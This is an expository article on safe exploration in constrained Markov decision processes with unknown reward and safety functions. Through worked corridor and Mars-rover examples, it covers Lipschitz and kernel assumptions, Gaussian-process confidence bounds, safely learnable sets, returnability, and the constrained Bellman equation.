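# Safe exploration in constrained Markov decision processes with unknown reward and safety functions

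## Markov decision processes in which reward and safety must both be learned

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn this way when some errors are unacceptable. In an especially hard form of the problem, the agent does not know at first where the reward is or which places are dangerous, and it must learn both without ever entering a dangerous place.

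The usual example is a Mars rover. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) describes one that has to collect geological samples in an unfamiliar landscape without knowing the scientific value of a location or whether the terrain is safe. Nobody on Earth can steer it around the dangers in time. According to *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), which based its experiments on the Mars Science Laboratory, that rover could drive 20 metres before it received new instructions and could climb slopes of at most 30°. A rover that never moved would be safe but useless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) therefore starts from the premise that the rover's purpose is scientific and that safety is a condition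 on how it pursues that purpose.

### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of states, actions, transitions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Wachi and Sui write theirs as a tuple (S, A, f, r, g, γ). S is a finite set of states, which for the rover are the cells of a grid over the terrain. A is a finite set of actions: stay, up, right, down, left. The transition function f gives the state f(s, a) that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The function r gives each state a reward between 0 and some maximum, and g gives it a safety value. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future. A state s is safe when g(s) ≥ h, where h is a fixed threshold.

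The agent knows everything in this list except r and g, which it learns about from noisy measurements it takes as it moves. Turchetta and colleagues treat transitions as known and deterministic even for a vehicle on loose ground, and put the uncertainty about the terrain into the safety function. In their model, a rover that drives north arrives one cell north, and g captures whether the slope is safe to drive on. For their Mars experiment, Murali and colleagues set g(s) = −tan α, where α is the slope angle at s, and put the limit at 29°, which makes h about −0.55. A 20° slope is therefore safe, with a safety value of −0.36, while a 35° slope is unsafe, with a value of −0.70.

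A policy π assigns an action to every state. With deterministic transitions it produces a single path s₀, s₁, s₂, … from any starting state, and its value there is the discounted sum of the rewards along the path:

V^π(s₀) = r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …

The agent collects each reward on arrival. (Wachi and Sui start the sum in their objective with the reward of the current state, but their Bellman equation with that of the next one. The choice makes no difference to which policy is best, because the agent is already in the current state whatever it does next.)

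Suppose for a moment that the agent knows r and that every state is safe. The highest value V(s) that any policy can reach from s then satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s′) + γ V(s′) }, where s′ = f(s, a)

From state s, the agent does best by choosing the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The unknown V appears on both sides, so this is a system of equations, one for each state.

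A two-state example shows how to solve it. A rover has a plain with reward 1 and a ridge with reward 3, and γ = ½. From the plain it can stay or drive up to the ridge; from the ridge it can only drive back down. The equations are:

V(plain) = max { 1 + ½ V(plain), 3 + ½ V(ridge) }

V(ridge) = 1 + ½ V(plain)

If driving up is the better action, substituting the equation for the ridge gives V(plain) = 3.5 + ¼ V(plain), so V(plain) = 14/3, or about 4.67, and V(ridge) = 10/3, or about 3.33. This assumption is correct, since staying on the plain for one turn would yield only 1 + ½ × 4.67 = 3.33. The standard method for larger problems is value iteration, which starts with V at zero everywhere, then repeatedly computes the right-hand sides and uses the results as the new V. In the example, the largest error halves every round because γ is ½, going from 4.67 to 2.33, 1.17 and 0.58.

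If the ridge is too steep to be safe, the rover can only stay on the plain, and the best value from there drops to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A rover that does not know g cannot tell whether the best value is 4.67 or 2. The obvious way to find out is to drive up the ridge, but the constraint may forbid that move.

The full problem is then to maximise the discounted sum of rewards subject to

g(s_t) ≥ h for every time step t ≥ 0

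where t counts from the agent's first move. There is no training period in which violations are free. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) puts the asymmetry plainly: poor performance during learning is tolerable, whereas safety has to hold in every episode. Since the measurements are noisy, no algorithm can promise this with certainty. What the theorems in this field offer is a joint guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, every state that the agent visits is safe, for a failure probability δ that the designer picks beforehand.

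### Constraints at every step and constraints on average

Most research on "constrained MDPs" concerns a different problem. In the usual formulation, which Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out, each state and action carries a cost c, and the policy must keep the expected discounted sum of costs below a bound b:

E { c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … } ≤ b

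This formulation is practical because the cost has the same form as the value function. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that an algorithm can therefore add the cost to the reward with a weight and optimise the two together. The formulation is sensible for budgeting fuel or wear, but poorly suited to hazards such as a cliff, where a single failure can be catastrophic.

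Suppose a fall over the cliff has a cost of 1, the bound is 0.5 and costs are discounted by 0.9 per step. A policy that drives the rover over the edge at step 7 has a total cost of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and satisfies the constraint. The constraint can also allow falls because it averages over runs. If the transitions are random and a policy ends in a fall in one run out of a hundred, its expected cost is at most 0.01, far below the bound. A bound of zero would rule out both policies, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are zero with probability 1. But it would not prevent falls while the agent was learning its final policy. Murali and colleagues likewise object that guarantees that hold only in expectation or only after convergence are not enough when one violation can do the damage.

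Wachi and colleagues compare seven related formulations of the safety constraint, including the one that requires the cost to stay below a fixed threshold at every step with probability 1. They prove that limiting the cumulative cost of every run, rather than the average across runs, is a special case of a per-step constraint with a varying threshold, which at each step equals the remaining budget. In their overview of algorithms, the choice of constraint is also closely tied to when safety is guaranteed. Seven of the eight algorithms they list for the fixed per-step threshold guarantee safety during training, while almost none of the online algorithms for the expected cumulative cost do. Only one of the eight, Wachi and Sui's, also has a guarantee about the reward.

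An older approach to safe exploration uses no safety function. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), defined safety through ergodicity, which means roughly that the agent can always recover from where it has gone. They showed that finding the best exploration policy among those that are safe in this sense is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist, and they instead gave an efficient algorithm that is safe but possibly suboptimal. Turchetta and colleagues also required that the agent be able to return, but they separated this requirement from whether a state is itself dangerous. This reduced the computation and gave them a numerical function g that an agent can estimate from data.

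### What the agent has to assume

Without further assumptions, the problem cannot be solved, because the agent starts with no measurements to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. The methods in this line of work therefore start from a safe seed S₀, a set of states known to be safe before learning begins. Turchetta and colleagues note that one state is enough, provided that some action leads from it back to itself. For a rover, this could be a spot of firm ground where it can stand still.

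To justify leaving the seed S₀, the agent needs g to be regular in some sense, with similar states having similar safety values. If g could jump by any amount from one cell to the next, measurements inside S₀ would give no information about neighboring cells.

The simplest way to state this is Lipschitz continuity. There is a constant L such that

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

for all pairs of states, where d is the distance between them. Say that L is 0.5 per cell, that h is 0, and that the agent has established that g is at least 0.8 where it stands. Then g is at least 0.3 one cell away, and the agent can certify that cell without ever having been there. Two cells away the bound is −0.2, which certifies nothing.

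A Lipschitz constant records only the steepest change anywhere on the map. Kernels allow a finer description. A kernel k(s, s′) measures how strongly the values at two states should go together, and a common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(s, s′) = exp( −d(s, s′)² / 2ℓ² )

Here ℓ is a length scale. If ℓ is two cells, the kernel value is 0.88 for adjacent cells and 0.14 for cells four apart. Turchetta and colleagues modelled the heights of the Martian surface using a somewhat rougher kernel, the Matérn kernel, with a length scale of 14.5 metres.

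Every kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of all weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different states, together with the limits of such sums. Each function g in this space has a norm ‖g‖, which is larger for rougher functions. On a finite set of states, ‖g‖² = **g**ᵀK⁻¹**g**, where **g** is the vector of safety values and K is the matrix of kernel values between the states. For two adjacent cells with the kernel value of 0.88 from above, the norm is 1.03 if both have safety value 1, and 4.13 if one has 1 and the other −1. Researchers assume that ‖g‖ ≤ B for some known number B, and B = 2 would rule out the second function.

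Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, give the reason why a small norm keeps a function from changing quickly. For any two states,

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ ‖g‖ · √( k(s, s) + k(s′, s′) − 2k(s, s′) )

For the squared exponential kernel, the square root is never larger than d(s, s′)/ℓ, so a norm bound B implies a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ. A Lipschitz constant does not imply a norm bound, which helps to explain why Murali and colleagues, who assume a known L and no norm bound, describe their assumptions as milder than Wachi and Sui's. Norm bounds are still commonly assumed. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), for example, assumes one, along with a safe starting set, for agents whose moves have random outcomes. B still has to be chosen, however, and Tokmak et al. (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, say it is unclear how to reliably obtain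 the norm of an unknown function.

### From measurements to confidence intervals

The agent now needs to predict reward and safety in states it has not visited from a few noisy measurements. The standard tool is the Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, define a GP as a collection of random variables, one for each input, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel specifies the covariances, and the prior mean is usually zero.

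Suppose that the agent has taken measurements y₁, …, y_t at the states s₁, …, s_t, with noise of variance σ_n². Write **y** for the vector of measurements, **k**(s) for the vector of kernel values between s and the measured states, and K for the matrix of kernel values among the measured states. The updated estimate at any state s, visited or not, has the mean and variance

μ_t(s) = **k**(s)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ **y**

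σ_t²(s) = k(s, s) − **k**(s)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ **k**(s)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, and nearby ones generally get the most weight. The variance is the original variance minus the part that the measurements explain. The measured values **y** do not appear in the variance, so once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, the agent can calculate in advance how much a measurement will reduce its uncertainty.

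Chowdhury and Gopalan stress that the Gaussian process is only an aid to designing the algorithm. The true function is fixed and unknown, and the guarantee requires its norm to be at most B, so there is no need to assume that the Martian terrain was drawn at random from a Gaussian process.

The agent uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ to form a confidence interval at each state, with lower bound l = μ − βσ, upper bound u = μ + βσ and width w = u − l, for some multiplier β. To see how a single measurement affects the intervals at nearby states, suppose the rover stands in a row of cells. The kernel is squared exponential with a length scale of 2 and a variance of 1 (the settings of Wachi and Sui's synthetic test), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and β is 2. Before any measurement, the interval at every cell runs from −2 to 2. The rover then measures a safety value of 1 in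 its own cell.

| Distance from the measured cell | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Lower bound l | Upper bound u | Width w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 1.83 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 | 2.20 | 3.19 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.99 | −1.85 | 2.12 | 3.96 |

The interval for the neighbouring cell has shrunk to less than half its width, although the rover has not been there. The interval four cells away has barely changed. If the threshold h is 0, the neighbour's interval is just too wide to show that the cell is safe, and measuring the first cell again will not help. Even infinitely many measurements there, if they averaged 1, would leave the neighbour with a standard deviation of 0.47 and a lower bound slightly below 0. In this case the Lipschitz bound is tighter. With L = 0.5, the lower bound of 0.79 in the rover's own cell implies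 a safety value of at least 0.29 in the neighbouring cell, so the rover may drive there. A measurement in that second cell then cuts the interval's width at the third from 3.19 to 1.36.

The multiplier 2 in the example is a round number. For the intervals to contain the true function at all states and all times together, with probability at least 1 − δ, β has to be chosen with more care. Chowdhury and Gopalan use

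β_t = B + R √( 2(Γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

where R limits the size of the noise and Γ is the maximum information gain, which is explained below. A rougher function (larger B) or a noisier sensor (larger R) makes the intervals wider. A stricter failure probability costs surprisingly little. With B = R = 1 and Γ = 5, going from δ = 5% to δ = 0.1% raises the multiplier from 5.2 to 6.1.

Information gain measures how much a set of measurements reveals about the whole function. For measurements at a set of states A with kernel matrix K_A, Srinivas and colleagues give it as

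I = ½ log det( I + σ_n⁻² K_A )

where the I inside the determinant is the identity matrix. In the rover's row of cells, the first measurement yields 2.31 units. A second one far away yields another 2.31, since it is about a practically unrelated part of the map. In the adjacent cell it yields 1.59, and in the same cell again only 0.34. The maximum information gain Γ_t is the most that any t measurements could yield, and it reflects how many effectively independent things there are to learn about g. If g may change rapidly from state to state, Γ_t is large, the intervals are wide, and the agent needs more measurements before it can certify anything. For smooth functions it grows slowly: with the squared exponential kernel on a two-dimensional map, no faster than the cube of the logarithm of t. The multiplier β therefore creeps upward as the agent goes on exploring, while the standard deviation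 at a state that it keeps measuring falls roughly with the square root of the number of measurements, so the interval there still closes in on the true value.

The agent models the unknown reward r in the same way as the safety function g, with a separate kernel, norm bound and intervals. If it overestimates r at some state, it collects less reward than expected there and corrects its estimate, but overestimating g may lead it into an unsafe state where it is too badly damaged to continue learning.

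## The states that can be learned to be safe without a violation

An agent that must never enter an unsafe state cannot explore everything. A plateau beyond a canyon may be safe and full of interesting rocks, but a rover that can learn whether the crossing is safe only by trying it will never collect them. A fair benchmark leaves those rocks out, because no other rover under the same restrictions would collect them either.

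Turchetta and colleagues described the best that any algorithm could achieve as a set of states, the safely learnable set R̄_ε(S₀). They built it from operators, which are rules that turn one set of states into another. One operator picks out the states that the agent can certify as safe from where it is, another the states it can reach, and a third the states it can return from. This construction uses the true safety function g, which the agent does not know, so the agent cannot compute the set. The set serves as a benchmark for analysing the agent's algorithm.

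### Certifying a state without visiting it

Suppose that the agent can already move safely within some set S, which at the beginning is the seed S₀. It can measure g at each state in S as often as it likes, but because of the noise it never learns the exact value. Turchetta and colleagues grant it knowledge up to an accuracy ε: at a state s′ in S, it can establish that the safety value is at least g(s′) − ε, but perhaps no more than that. By the Lipschitz condition, it can then certify every state in

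R_ε^safe(S) = S ∪ { s : g(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in S }

(Turchetta and colleagues write > in the definition and ≥ in their proofs. The two differ only when the left-hand side equals h exactly.)

A corridor of five cells will serve as an example. Neighbouring cells are a distance of 1 apart, L is 1, h is 0, and a rover can move left, move right or stay. It starts in cell 0, the only state in the seed. The true safety values are:

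| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

With ε = 0.1, the rover can certify cell 1 from cell 0, because 1.5 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.4. It cannot yet certify cell 2, which is twice as far away, because 1.5 − 0.1 − 2 = −0.6.

### Getting there and back

If the agent could jump to any state, certification would be enough. This is the case in safe Bayesian optimization, where an engineer looks for a machine's best settings without ever trying a dangerous one, and can switch directly to any certified setting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the analysis of SafeOpt, a well-known algorithm for this task, repeatedly adds all the settings that must be safe given the Lipschitz condition, until none are left to add.

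A rover has to drive. A certified state may lie on a ledge whose only access is from the far side, across ground that the rover cannot certify. The second operator therefore gives the states that the agent can get to from S in one step, along with S itself:

R^reach(S) = S ∪ { f(s′, a) : s′ in S, a in A }

The one-step limit does not permanently exclude more distant states. The whole expansion repeats, so a state two steps away is considered in the next round.

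The agent must also be able to come back. For a target set T, the one-step returnability operator gives T itself and the states in S from which a single action leads into T:

R^ret(S, T) = T ∪ { s in S : f(s, a) is in T for some action a }

The way back may take more than one step. Suppose a one-way track leads from A to B to C and back to A. With A as the target, the first application adds C. The second, with A and C as the target, adds B. Repeating this until nothing changes gives R̄^ret(S, T), which contains every state from which some path through S leads to T. On a finite map this takes at most as many applications as there are states, since a path that never visits a state twice cannot be longer than that.

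A single step of expansion combines the three conditions:

R_ε(S) = R_ε^safe(S) ∩ R^reach(S) ∩ R̄^ret( R_ε^safe(S), S )

The last term requires a return path made up entirely of states that the agent can certify before it leaves S. On the track around the hill, a rover at A may drive to B only if it can certify both B and C from A. Otherwise it might reach B and find that the only way back is dangerous. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) illustrates both kinds of exclusion in a small graph, which has one certified state that no safe path leads to and another from which the agent would eventually have to move to a state that might be unsafe.

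### The origin of returnability

The requirement to return comes from Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They compare it to how skiers avoid going down into a valley with no lift back up.

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent does not know the transitions, which may be random, so they could not require a guaranteed return. They imagined instead that someone recalls the agent at a random moment. A policy is safe at level 0.98, for example, if there is a single return policy, which the agent can name in advance, that would then bring it back to its home state with probability at least 0.98. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way home is the upper road on one and the lower road on the other. Moldovan and Abbeel count this trip as unsafe because the agent does not know which road leads home, even though one of them does. The operator R_ε similarly requires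 the agent to certify the way back before it sets out.

They tested the idea in a simulation on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, where the rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could not go back up many of the slopes it descended. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing the entropy of its height map, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, by 3,214. With the constraint, the reduction was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Being able to return thus helped the rover learn. But these results come from a single stretch of terrain, and the loosest of the three safety requirements gave by far the largest reduction.

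Moldovan and Abbeel also argued that safety is a property of policies and cannot be a property of states. In their counterexample, a safe policy and an unsafe one begin with the same action in the same state, and which one is safe depends on what the agent does later and how often. A risk that is tolerable once may be intolerable if repeated. This is a good objection to safe sets in general, but it does not apply to the sets of Turchetta and colleagues, who assume known and deterministic transitions. In their model, whether a certified path home exists does not depend on the agent's earlier actions, and the transitions carry no risk that could accumulate.

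Later work has kept the three conditions. Wachi and Sui, as well as Murali and colleagues, use them in nearly the same form, but replace g − ε with the agent's lower bound l because the agent does not know g. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, where moves have random outcomes, the agent first certifies states, then removes those without a safe return, and finally removes those without a safe arrival.

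### Repeating the step until it stops

Once the agent has explored R_ε(S₀), it can learn g to within ε there too and expand again. The safely learnable set R̄_ε(S₀) is the limit of this process:

S₀, R_ε(S₀), R_ε(R_ε(S₀)), …

Each round either adds at least one state or changes nothing, and once a round changes nothing, no later round can change anything. If the map is finite, the expansion therefore stops eventually.

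Turchetta and colleagues require that the states in the seed can all reach one another without leaving the seed. The same then holds for R̄_ε(S₀), because each new state has a certified path in and a certified path out, and the states on the path out join the set in later rounds. The agent can thus explore in any order without cutting itself off from a part of the set that later turns out to be the most rewarding.

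In the corridor the rover can always turn round, so only the certification test matters. No safety value is as high as 2, which means that the rover can never certify a cell two steps away, and each round adds at most one cell:

| Set so far | Test for the next cell | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | g(0) − ε − 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| {0, 1} | g(1) − ε − 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| {0, 1, 2} | g(2) − ε − 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
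| {0, 1, 2, 3} | g(3) − ε − 1 | 0.5 | not reached |

At ε = 0.1, the rover certifies all five cells. At ε = 0.3, the expansion stops at {0, 1, 2}, although the next cell is the safest in the corridor. This change occurs at ε = 0.2. Above 0.4, the rover also loses cell 2, and above 0.5 it cannot leave the seed. Worse accuracy can only shrink the certified set, but the set shrinks in jumps, so a small loss of accuracy can cut the agent off from a large region behind one narrow passage.

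### Safe states that the set leaves out

If g(2) is 0.9 instead of 1.2, every cell is still safe, and g still changes by less than 1 from cell to cell. But the lower bound on g at the next cell is now 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the expansion stops at cell 2 even at ε = 0, when the rover's measurements are perfect.

A rover that knows only L must be this cautious to guarantee safety. A second corridor with the safety values 1.5, 1.4, 0.9, −0.1 and 0 also satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, and it has the same values as the first corridor in cells 0 to 2. A rover that has seen only those cells cannot tell which corridor it is in, so any algorithm that drives on to cell 3 in the first corridor will do the same in the second, where cell 3 is unsafe.

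Part of the problem is the size of the cells. Suppose a finer map adds a cell halfway between each pair of neighbours, and g changes evenly between them. The rover then needs a margin of only 0.5 to take a step. It can certify the new cell after cell 2 (0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4), measure 1.25 there, and go on to cell 3. As the cells get smaller, the margin L·d shrinks towards zero, and in the limit the rover only needs a path on which g stays above h + ε. Turchetta and colleagues ran into this limitation in their Mars experiment, where the terrain model had a resolution of one metre and they had to tune the GP's settings to get both safety and satisfactory exploration. They write that with a finer map, more cautious settings would also have allowed the rover to certify neighbouring states.

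The other hard case is the skiers' valley. Suppose the original corridor, with ε = 0.1, also has a valley next to cell 2, at a distance of 1 from it and with a safety value of 1.5. The rover can drop into the valley but can then only stay there. The valley is one step from cell 2 and passes the certification test from there, as 1.2 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.1. But R_ε excludes it in every round because no path leads back, even though a rover that dropped in would satisfy g(s_t) ≥ h forever.

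Returnability is thus stricter than the safety constraint. Turchetta and colleagues justify it by noting that the agent could get stuck in a state without any safe actions, but in this valley staying put is a safe action. Requiring that the agent can always continue through certified states would be enough to avoid getting stuck without a safe action. The stricter condition protects exploration, since a rover that dropped into the valley too early would never learn about cells 3 and 4. However, if the valley holds the richest deposits, the benchmark value V* does not include them.

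### What the agent could infer without the Lipschitz bound

Turchetta and colleagues describe R̄_ε(S₀) as the largest set that any algorithm could classify as safe. The two-corridor argument supports this claim if the agent knows nothing about the shape of g except its Lipschitz constant. But their theorems also assume a bound B on the norm of g, and such a bound can rule out the dangerous alternative.

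With a squared exponential kernel of length scale 2 and B = 2, the Lipschitz constant is B/ℓ = 1, the same as in the corridor. Suppose the rover measures safety values of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 in cells 0 to 2, without noise. Under the Lipschitz bound it must stop at cell 2, because the lower bound for cell 3 is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The GP uses all three measurements and predicts a value of 0.696 for cell 3, with a standard deviation of 0.214. Without noise the multiplier β equals B, so the lower bound is 0.696 − 2 × 0.214 = 0.268, and the rover may drive on. The Lipschitz bound cannot exclude a value of −0.1 in cell 3, but g would have to bend so sharply to reach it that its norm would exceed 4, which is above the limit of B = 2.

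What the agent can learn safely therefore depends on how it draws its inferences. Bottero and colleagues say so explicitly: SafeOpt's largest reachable set rests on the Lipschitz condition, while theirs rests on the GP alone. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, define a set of this second kind for safe Bayesian optimization. In the notation used here, one step of its expansion is

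S ∪ { s : g(s) − β·( η(s; S) + ε ) ≥ h }

where η(s; S) is the standard deviation that remains at s even if the agent knows g perfectly on S. In the example above, η is 0.214 for cell 3. (The deduction should arguably be larger. Their confidence interval extends β standard deviations to either side of the mean, so its lower end can lie up to 2βη below the true value.) There are no conditions for reaching a state or returning from it, because the optimizer can jump.

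Hübotter and colleagues also point out a limitation that remains for any choice of L. If the Lipschitz test certifies s from s′, it certifies every point on the straight line between them, so a single unsafe point on that line blocks the expansion. In one of their experiments, unsafe stretches separated three safe regions, one of which was unknown at the start. Their method, using a kernel with a built-in sine pattern, found that region within 100 samples, and SafeOpt did not. Finding a separate safe region would help a rover less, because the rover would still have to find a safe way around the unsafe stretch.

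The Lipschitz bound can certify a state that the GP does not, as it did for the neighbouring cell after the single measurement in the earlier example with the row of cells. An agent that trusts both assumptions can use the higher of the two lower bounds. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) starts from GP bounds and adds a known Lipschitz constant, which can enlarge both the certified set and the part of it that the agent can reach and return from.

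Theorists keep the Lipschitz version partly because it makes proofs easier. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), which applies the same ideas to control systems, proves full exploration for a variant of its algorithm that uses the Lipschitz constant directly. Experiments often drop the Lipschitz version. In their experiment on Martian terrain, Turchetta and colleagues certified states directly from the GP's intervals and used L only to choose where to measure. The rover's safe set therefore expanded by a different rule from the one that defines R̄_ε(S₀), so we can't tell from R̄_ε(S₀) how far the rover could have gone.

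### When exploration is complete

Let S_t be the set of states that an algorithm has classified as safe after t rounds. Turchetta and colleagues speak of complete safe exploration if the agent visits no unsafe state and

R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ lim S_t ⊆ R̄_0(S₀)

where the limit is for t going to infinity. By the first inclusion, the algorithm finds everything that it can learn with an accuracy of ε. By the second, it certifies nothing that perfect measurements would not have justified.

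This makes R̄_ε(S₀) a minimum, even though Turchetta and colleagues introduce it as the most that an algorithm can achieve, because ε is the largest error the agent may make and its actual error may be smaller. In the original corridor with ε = 0.3, the lower limit is {0, 1, 2} and the upper limit is all five cells. Suppose the rover has narrowed g(2) to an interval of width 0.3. If the interval runs from 1.05 to 1.35, its lower end is above 1, so the rover certifies cell 3 and then cell 4. If it runs from 0.95 to 1.25, the rover stops at cell 2. Both intervals contain the true value of 1.2, and both explorations count as complete.

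The upper limit is not absolute either. In the corridor with values 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9, R̄_0(S₀) ends at cell 2, so a rover that certified cell 3 from its GP interval would fail the definition without having made a mistake.

For an algorithm that uses the Lipschitz bound, the two limits coincide when ε is small enough. The expansion at ε = 0 relies on a finite number of certification tests, and unless one of them holds with equality, they all still hold for some positive ε. In the original corridor, any ε below 0.2 is small enough. But the rover cannot compute this threshold in advance, because it depends on the safety value of cell 2, which the rover has not yet visited.

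## The optimal value function and Bellman equation on the safely learnable set

The set R̄_ε(S₀) contains the states that a rover can learn to be safe, but a list of states does not tell us how much reward the rover could earn there. Wachi and Sui therefore define a benchmark value V*, the highest discounted reward obtainable by a policy that stays in R̄_ε(S₀). They give it as the solution of a Bellman equation:

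V*(s) = max over s′ in R̄_ε(S₀) of { r(s′) + γ V*(s′) }

This is the usual Bellman equation, except that the next state s′ must lie in the safely learnable set. The safety function g and the threshold h do not appear in it because they only affect which states are in the set.

### The equation with actions

Taken literally, the equation lets the agent pick any state in the set as its next one, however far away. The right-hand side would then be the same for every s, and all states would have the same value. Wachi and Sui cannot mean this, since their rover moves one cell at a time, and in the proof of one of their lemmas they rewrite the maximum as a maximum over actions. With the actions written out, the equation is

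V*(s) = max over actions a with f(s, a) in R̄_ε(S₀) of { r(s′) + γ V*(s′) }, where s′ = f(s, a)

The lemma gives an action that leaves the set a value of 0 instead of forbidding it, by multiplying the term for each action by 1 if the next state is in the set and by 0 if it is not. This makes no difference as long as all rewards are positive, as Wachi and Sui assume, because a move inside the set is then always worth more than 0. But if every step had a reward of −0.1 and γ were 0.9, staying in the set forever would be worth −1, and leaving it would look like the better choice. The version above, which forbids such actions, works for rewards of either sign.

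### Why there is exactly one solution

The maximum is defined only if every state in the set has at least one action that stays in the set. Returnability guarantees such an action for states outside the seed, because the next state on the certified path back is also in the set.

The seed needs a separate argument. If it has several states, they can all reach one another within the seed, so each has an action that stays inside. If it has only one state, that state must have an action that leads back to itself. The formal condition that Turchetta and colleagues place on the seed does not enforce this, because it lets a state reach itself in zero steps. Their Mars rover had no action for staying put, so it would need a seed of at least two cells.

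To see that the equation has only one solution, let T be the operator that takes any function V on the set and returns the right-hand side:

(TV)(s) = max over actions a with f(s, a) in R̄_ε(S₀) of { r(s′) + γ V(s′) }

A solution is a function that T leaves unchanged. Let D be the largest difference between two functions V and W in any state. For each action, the reward r(s′) is the same for both functions, so the terms in braces differ by at most γD. The largest terms therefore also differ by at most γD, so T is a contraction with factor γ. If V and W are both solutions, then TV = V and TW = W, so D ≤ γD. Since γ < 1, D must be 0, and V and W are the same function.

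The existence of a solution follows from the Banach fixed point theorem. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses this theorem to show that an operator of this kind has a unique fixed point, and that applying the operator repeatedly converges to it from any starting function. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the operator for state-action values is a contraction. Their agent can take every action in every state, but the argument still holds for a subset of actions, as long as each state has at least one permitted action and the permitted actions do not depend on V.

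It remains to check that this solution is the most that a policy can earn. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … that stays in the set, the equation implies V*(s₀) ≥ r(s₁) + γV*(s₁), then V*(s₁) ≥ r(s₂) + γV*(s₂), and so on. Substituting the first n of these inequalities into one another gives

V*(s₀) ≥ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r(s_n) + γⁿ V*(s_n)

The last term goes to zero as n grows, so no path inside the set has a return greater than V*(s₀). If the agent takes a maximizing action at every step, all the inequalities become equalities and its return is exactly V*(s₀).

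### The values in the corridor

The corridor of five cells, with safety values 1.5, 1.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.5, now needs rewards. Suppose that cells 0 to 3 have a reward of 0.1, that cell 4 has a reward of 1, and that γ = 0.9. At ε = 0.1 the safely learnable set contains all five cells. If the best plan is to drive right and then stay in cell 4, the values follow one by one from the far end:

V*(4) = 1 + 0.9 × V*(4), so V*(4) = 10

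V*(3) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

V*(2) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1

V*(1) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.29

V*(0) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 8.29 = 7.561

Cells 3 and 4 have the same value because the rover collects a reward on arrival, and from either cell it can be in cell 4 after one step.

Value iteration finds these numbers without having to guess the plan:

| Round | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
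| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.729 | 2.539 | 3.439 | 3.439 |
| 10 | 4.074 | 4.803 | 5.613 | 6.513 | 6.513 |
| Limit | 7.561 | 8.29 | 9.1 | 10 | 10 |

After k rounds, each number is the most the rover can earn in k steps. Cell 4 is four steps away from cell 0, so its reward first affects the value of cell 0 in round 4. From then on, every cell's value is 10 × 0.9^k below its final value, a gap of 6.561 in round 4 and 3.487 in round 10.

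The error falls below 0.01 after 66 rounds. Chen and colleagues give a general upper bound on the number of rounds: the logarithm of the ratio between the initial error and the desired one, divided by 1 − γ. Here the bound is ln(1000)/0.1, or about 69. It does not depend on the number of states, so a map with a million cells and the same initial error would need no more rounds than the corridor, although each round would take longer.

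Computing V* requires knowing r and the set R̄_ε(S₀). A researcher running a simulation knows the true reward and safety functions and can compute V* easily, but the simulated rover has no access to them.

### How V* depends on the accuracy ε

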